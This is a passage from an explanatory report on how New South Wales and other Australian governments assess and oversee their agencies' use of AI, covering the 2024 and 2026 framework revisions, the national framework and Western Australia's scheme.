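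If Revenue NSW had assessed the whole process, the outcome would have depended on its own risk rating, unless the system had cost more than $5 million or used Digital Restart Fund money. The agency believed its human check had dealt with the legal doubts, so it would naturally have rated the remaining risk as low. But by March 2022 the Ombudsman had published the barristers' advice that the process was still unlawful, which would have made a low rating difficult to defend. Self-rating might therefore have worked in this case, but only because an outside body had already found the problem.

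The committee might have been useful if the system had reached it. Oppermann told the first hearing that a person who is "effectively a rubber stamp" is not really a human in the loop. He contrasted this with the state's cameras for catching drivers on their phones, where a person looks at each image and has the time and authority to reject it. An official approving thousands of garnishee orders because the lights were green would have struggled to meet that standard. Ho's list of recurring risks also included compliance with legislation.

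However, the committee might not have caught the flaw, because it concentrated on data and algorithms, and the flaw concerned a point of statutory interpretation on which two senior lawyers later disagreed. The NSW Ombudsman warned in 2023 that following the framework would not necessarily show whether an agency's use of AI was consistent with the law that gave the agency its power. Revenue NSW could also have declined the committee's advice, as it had declined the Ombudsman's suggestion in 2018.

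The committee would probably not have seen the system, mainly because the software was too simple to count as AI. The Ombudsman's office learned of it through complaints from people whose money had disappeared. But people complain only if they know that something has happened to them. Miller told NSW Parliament's inquiry that a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a system is fair. A debtor with an empty bank account knows that something is wrong, but an applicant moved down a waiting list by a biased program may notice only that the wait is long.

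## The 2024 revision and the national framework

Digital NSW rewrote the framework in 2024 mainly because of generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. Brookes reported that public servants did not see the risks of these tools because they were so easy to use. Jessica Ho, the director of ICT assurance, said in an interview published by Digital NSW that many people "do not think they're using AI, when they are".

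The government approved the changes in May 2024 and published the new version in July. It was to take effect in October, according to InnovationAus. The AI Assurance Framework became the AI Assessment Framework, but agencies still assessed themselves, answering questions under the same five ethics principles and choosing their own residual risk rating. Generative AI now counted as higher risk.

The government also merged AI assurance into the ICT Assurance Framework, which it renamed the Digital Assurance Framework. Central officials would look at the AI in any digital project worth more than $5 million, and in some smaller, high-risk ones. Ho said this let them consider whether an AI system was suitable before the government paid to build it.

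A new circular made the revised framework compulsory, but sources give different numbers for it. OpenGov Asia's 2024 report, which closely followed the official web page of the time, gives DCS-2024-01. A later version of that page, Digital NSW's *NSW Artificial Intelligence Assessment Framework* (2024), gives DCS-2024-04, as does Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework*, a case study written for public servants. DCS-2024-04 is the safer number to cite because the department now uses it.

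### A higher threshold for outside review

In 2022, projects with a residual risk of mid-range or higher went to the AI Review Committee. *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems?* (Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues, 2025) explains that the 2024 version raised the threshold to high or very high. After this change, an agency with a mid-range rating had to get an independent risk audit and run a pilot before expanding the system, but it only had to consider asking for a committee review.

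Under these rules, even the officers who rated the hypothetical hardship-payment tool as mid-range could have proceeded with an audit and a pilot instead of going to the committee.

The committee reviewed only 14 projects in the framework's first year and a half, according to documents iTnews obtained under freedom of information laws, so it isn't clear that its workload needed reducing. The government may have expected many more referrals once it classed generative AI as higher risk.

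The $5 million figure caused confusion again. The NSW Government's launch announcement, *New AI Framework upholds safe use of transformative technology*, describes committee review as applying to projects that cost more than $5 million "and" are higher risk. By that wording, the committee would not review a higher-risk system that cost $5 million or less. The framework itself used only the risk rating, and agencies had to follow the framework, so the risk rating probably determined which projects were reviewed.

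The revision still covered only AI. NSW Government's *The NSW AI Assessment Framework* (2024) lists signs that a system may pose an elevated risk. One is that the system makes or directly influences a government decision with legal effects, as software does when it decides whether to issue fines. Revenue NSW's garnishee system would easily have met that description, but an agency had to determine whether it was using AI before it considered the risk.

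Bello y Villarino and colleagues used 163 of the systems from the Ombudsman's survey to test how much a rule covering only AI can leave out. Three-fifths of those that counted as high-risk under the NSW criteria did not meet the definition of AI in the European Union's AI Act. The researchers used the EU definition because the NSW definition, roughly a computer doing what would normally take human intelligence, was too loose for outsiders to apply.

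The three-fifths figure therefore doesn't measure what NSW missed. Digital NSW advised staff to use the framework when in doubt, which should have brought in some systems that the EU definition excludes. But the researchers point out that staff had a reason to decide they weren't using AI, since the label meant extra work and possibly outside scrutiny.

### The inquiry's recommendations and the Office for AI

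The upper house committee tabled its report, with 12 recommendations, on 25 July 2024, according to the NSW Legislative Council's *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence in New South Wales* (2024). It called for a chief AI officer for the whole government, others in departments and agencies, and an urgent review of gaps in the law, as reported in iTnews' *NSW gov asked to employ multiple 'chief AI officers'*. It asked the government only to "consider" keeping a public register of automated decision-making systems and to "investigate" creating an Office of AI.

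The government agreed in principle in October 2024 to investigate such an office. InnovationAus' *NSW government sets up centralised AI office* reports that Jihad Dib, the Minister for Customer Service and Digital Government, announced the Office for AI in September 2025. It is part of Digital NSW and has an initial term of two years.

The NSW Government tasked the Office for AI with speeding up agencies' use of AI as well as setting standards for it. The office would also write an operational policy and implement the AI Assessment Framework across agencies, according to iTnews' *NSW government unveils new Office for AI*. These roles are in some tension, because the people responsible for encouraging AI also design the test that can slow its adoption. The appointment of an independent committee chair at the same time eases this tension a little.

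The rules on registers are narrower than the inquiry proposed. Agencies must now enter high-risk and critical AI systems in their own AI registers. Digital NSW's instructions do not require them to publish these registers, and the requirement to register systems does not cover automated systems without AI. A debtor could not use the registers to find out whether software had chosen their bank account for a garnishee order.

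### The redesign of January 2026

The government had planned to release another version of the framework by the end of 2025, but launched it on 27 January 2026. Pollock (2026), in *NSW govt redesigns AI framework for agencies*, and other journalists reported the launch that day. Officials had worked on the new version with Data61, the data science arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. According to CSIRO's *Building trust in government AI*, the NSW team created the basic model, and Data61 refined its logic, calibrated the scores and tested it.

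Agencies now fill in an Excel workbook with 16 questions, including how independently the system acts, what data it uses and which decisions it influences. The workbook calculates the risk level and lists the checks the agency must complete. High-risk and critical systems go to the AI Review Committee. The NSW Government made these changes to address the subjectivity of the old self-assessments.

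The calculation distinguishes between intrinsic risk and design risk, and better design can reduce only the latter. Intrinsic risk depends on the task's purpose, whether any harm would be irreversible, and how vulnerable the people affected are. It would exist even if a person or ordinary software did the work. Design risk comes from choices such as how much autonomy the system has, where the agency hosts it and whether people can get mistakes corrected.

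Data61 combined several sets of rules so that one might catch what another missed. Some rules flag uses that are dangerous in themselves, and others flag bad combinations, such as sensitive data with no means of redress. A further set checks for any remaining high risks. The workbook then calculates a total score and compares it with the earlier results, since a mismatch can indicate an unusual case. The design also includes 32 predefined critical uses, such as health diagnosis.

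The government gives the example of a public chatbot that helps people apply for services. It rates as high risk because it could collect sensitive personal information and influence the advice people receive. The agency must complete a privacy impact assessment and cybersecurity and legal reviews, meet accessibility requirements, and submit the chatbot to the committee. Under the earlier versions, an agency could have listed the same safeguards, decided that little risk remained, and not submitted the chatbot to the committee.

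This deals with much of the problem in the hardship-payment case. The designers deliberately avoided questions such as "have you used this safeguard?" But an agency still answers the questions itself, and some require judgement. An officer who believes that a late payment can always be corrected may still report that the harm is reversible. Apolitical's case study argues that an agency can no longer decide for itself that nothing further is needed, but this is true only if it has answered the questions honestly and well.

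The government says an assessment now takes less than 30 minutes instead of days. In Digital NSW's *AI for public servants*, Daniel Ward of the Office for AI put the old assessment at upwards of 40 hours and the new one at 15 minutes. The saving may well be real for a low-risk system, but for a high-risk one the half hour covers only the first 16 questions, and the reviews that follow could take much longer. A "deep dive" into further risks is optional, though the department recommends it.

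CSIRO reports testing the workbook's logic on more than 2,400 use cases and finding that it consistently identified the high-risk ones. Only 20 of these were reference cases, which the testers used to check the ratings against known answers. They came from NSW systems, examples in the EU law and recorded incidents. CSIRO gives no error rate. The exercise tested how the workbook handles a given set of answers, not whether busy officials will enter the right ones. CSIRO also tried the tool on non-technical staff and says they found it clearer and less tiring.

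The redesigned framework formally covers more than its predecessors. It applies to all government use of AI, "whether or not part of a formal project", which should include AI added through a supplier's software update. Digital NSW's page lists no exemption for off-the-shelf products. Agencies must repeat the assessment when a system's features, data, purpose or decisions change. But they will not have to reassess existing systems that have changed little since their last evaluation, according to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*. An inaccurate rating from 2022 could therefore remain in place for years.

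The Office for AI also plans to move the framework from Excel to a central system. Ward said this would make it easier to see how agencies were using AI. It could also finally give the government a count of completed assessments.

### How the national framework came about

While revising its own scheme, NSW helped write a national one. In June 2023, the federal, state and territory ministers for data and digital government agreed to work towards a consistent approach to AI in government. The federal and NSW governments co-chaired the working group. In February 2024, ministers agreed to establish an initial framework. All the governments had signed on by 21 June 2024, when the ministers met in Darwin and released the final text.

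The Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) sets out five "cornerstones" of assurance: governance, data governance, a risk-based approach, standards and procurement. It then lists practices under each of the eight federal AI Ethics Principles, which include fairness, reliability and safety, and contestability (a timely way for people to challenge an outcome).

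Like the NSW scheme, the national framework calls for case-by-case assessment of AI and a light burden where the risk is low, and it names the NSW self-assessment as a model for this. Both require clear responsibility for a system, although NSW specified four Responsible Officers and the national framework requires only identified roles and lines of accountability. For high-risk uses, governments should "consider" oversight by a review body, advisory body or risk committee, a body of the kind NSW already had.

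The national framework goes further in some respects. It says governments should tell people when AI may affect them, keep a register of its use, plan for the risks of old AI systems, and be ready to switch off a system with a problem they can't fix. To avoid arguments about definitions, it also suggests that staff consider an assessment whenever a supplier describes its product as AI, or even when members of the public believe it is.

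Each government decides how to put the national framework into practice. The framework sets no threshold for sending a project to outside experts, no deadline and no penalty. Its firmest wording, about what governments "will" do, mostly concerns human rights, discrimination, privacy and administrative law, where they already had legal duties. Any new obligation on NSW agencies had to come from the NSW Government.

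### Did NSW lay the foundation?

In its 2024 launch announcement, the NSW Government claimed that its safeguards had "formed the foundation" of the national model. The best support for this claim comes from the Digital Transformation Agency (2024), which advises the federal government on digital policy and co-chaired the working group with NSW. It wrote that the group used the NSW framework "as a baseline". This is strong evidence because a federal agency had no obvious reason to exaggerate a state's contribution.

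The national framework gives the main credit to the federal AI Ethics Principles, which it describes as its basis. Data61 and the federal industry department published these eight principles in 2019, a year before the NSW policy, and they organise the whole second half of the document. The drafters also drew on the existing practices of all the governments and on six listed publications, one of which was the NSW framework. In *National Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Gallagher, Husic and Dib, 2024), which announced the agreement, only Dib, the NSW minister, mentioned his state's work.

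NSW appears to have contributed the national framework's working method, while the principles were federal. "Foundation" is therefore a fair word for NSW's method but too strong for its role in the framework as a whole. Bello y Villarino and colleagues trace the method's idea of matching controls to risk to Canada's directive on automated decisions in its federal government. This casts some doubt on the national framework's description of NSW as the first in the world to mandate AI assurance, though the Canadian rules cover automated decisions rather than AI as such.

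The national framework has since influenced NSW in turn. The NSW Government says it aligned its 2026 redesign with that framework and the EU's AI Act.

### Federal rules since 2024

The national agreement left the federal government to write rules for its own agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency committed to developing and piloting an assurance framework, and in 2024 the government introduced a policy for the responsible use of AI in government. An AI technical standard followed in July 2025. A stronger version of the policy took effect on 15 December 2025, according to the Digital Transformation Agency (2026).

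Agencies' published statements illustrate what the policy now involves. According to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*, a page on a website that tracks changes to these statements, the department reported its progress against the policy's mandatory requirements in early 2026. It had staff training in place but was still developing its governance arrangements and its process for assessing AI uses, and had set a deadline of December 2026 for most of the work. The Fair Work Ombudsman, the federal workplace regulator, keeps an internal register of the AI uses that the policy covers, according to APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Ombudsman*.

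In October 2026, the federal privacy and information regulator named the officials accountable for its AI and committed to reporting high-risk uses to the Digital Transformation Agency, according to APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner*. This reporting gives a central office a record of where the high-risk systems are, whereas an NSW agency sends a high-risk system to a committee for advice.

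Like the NSW scheme, these rules require named officials and assessments of individual uses, but the similarity is weak evidence of borrowing because the national framework and several foreign models recommend the same things. The Digital Transformation Agency credited NSW in 2024 for the national framework, but it presented the 2025 policy as building on the federal government's own AI plan for the public service. *NSW artificial intelligence assessment framework*, an entry in the federal catalogue Australian Government Architecture, describes the NSW scheme as a tool for NSW agencies, not as a source of federal rules.

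### Western Australia's broader version

The NSW influence is easier to see in Western Australia, which introduced a compulsory AI Assurance Framework in March 2024. iTnews reported that the framework used five ethics principles and that projects went to an advisory board under almost the same risk, cost and funding criteria as NSW had used in 2022.

Western Australia also covered much of what NSW had left out. Agencies had to assess existing systems as well as new ones, and widely available products were not exempt. The rules extended to simple automation that does not learn, partly because of Robodebt, a federal scheme that used automated calculations to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients. A rule engine like Revenue NSW's would therefore have needed an assessment. According to the WA Government, agencies also send completed assessments to a central office, which enters them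 in a government-wide register.
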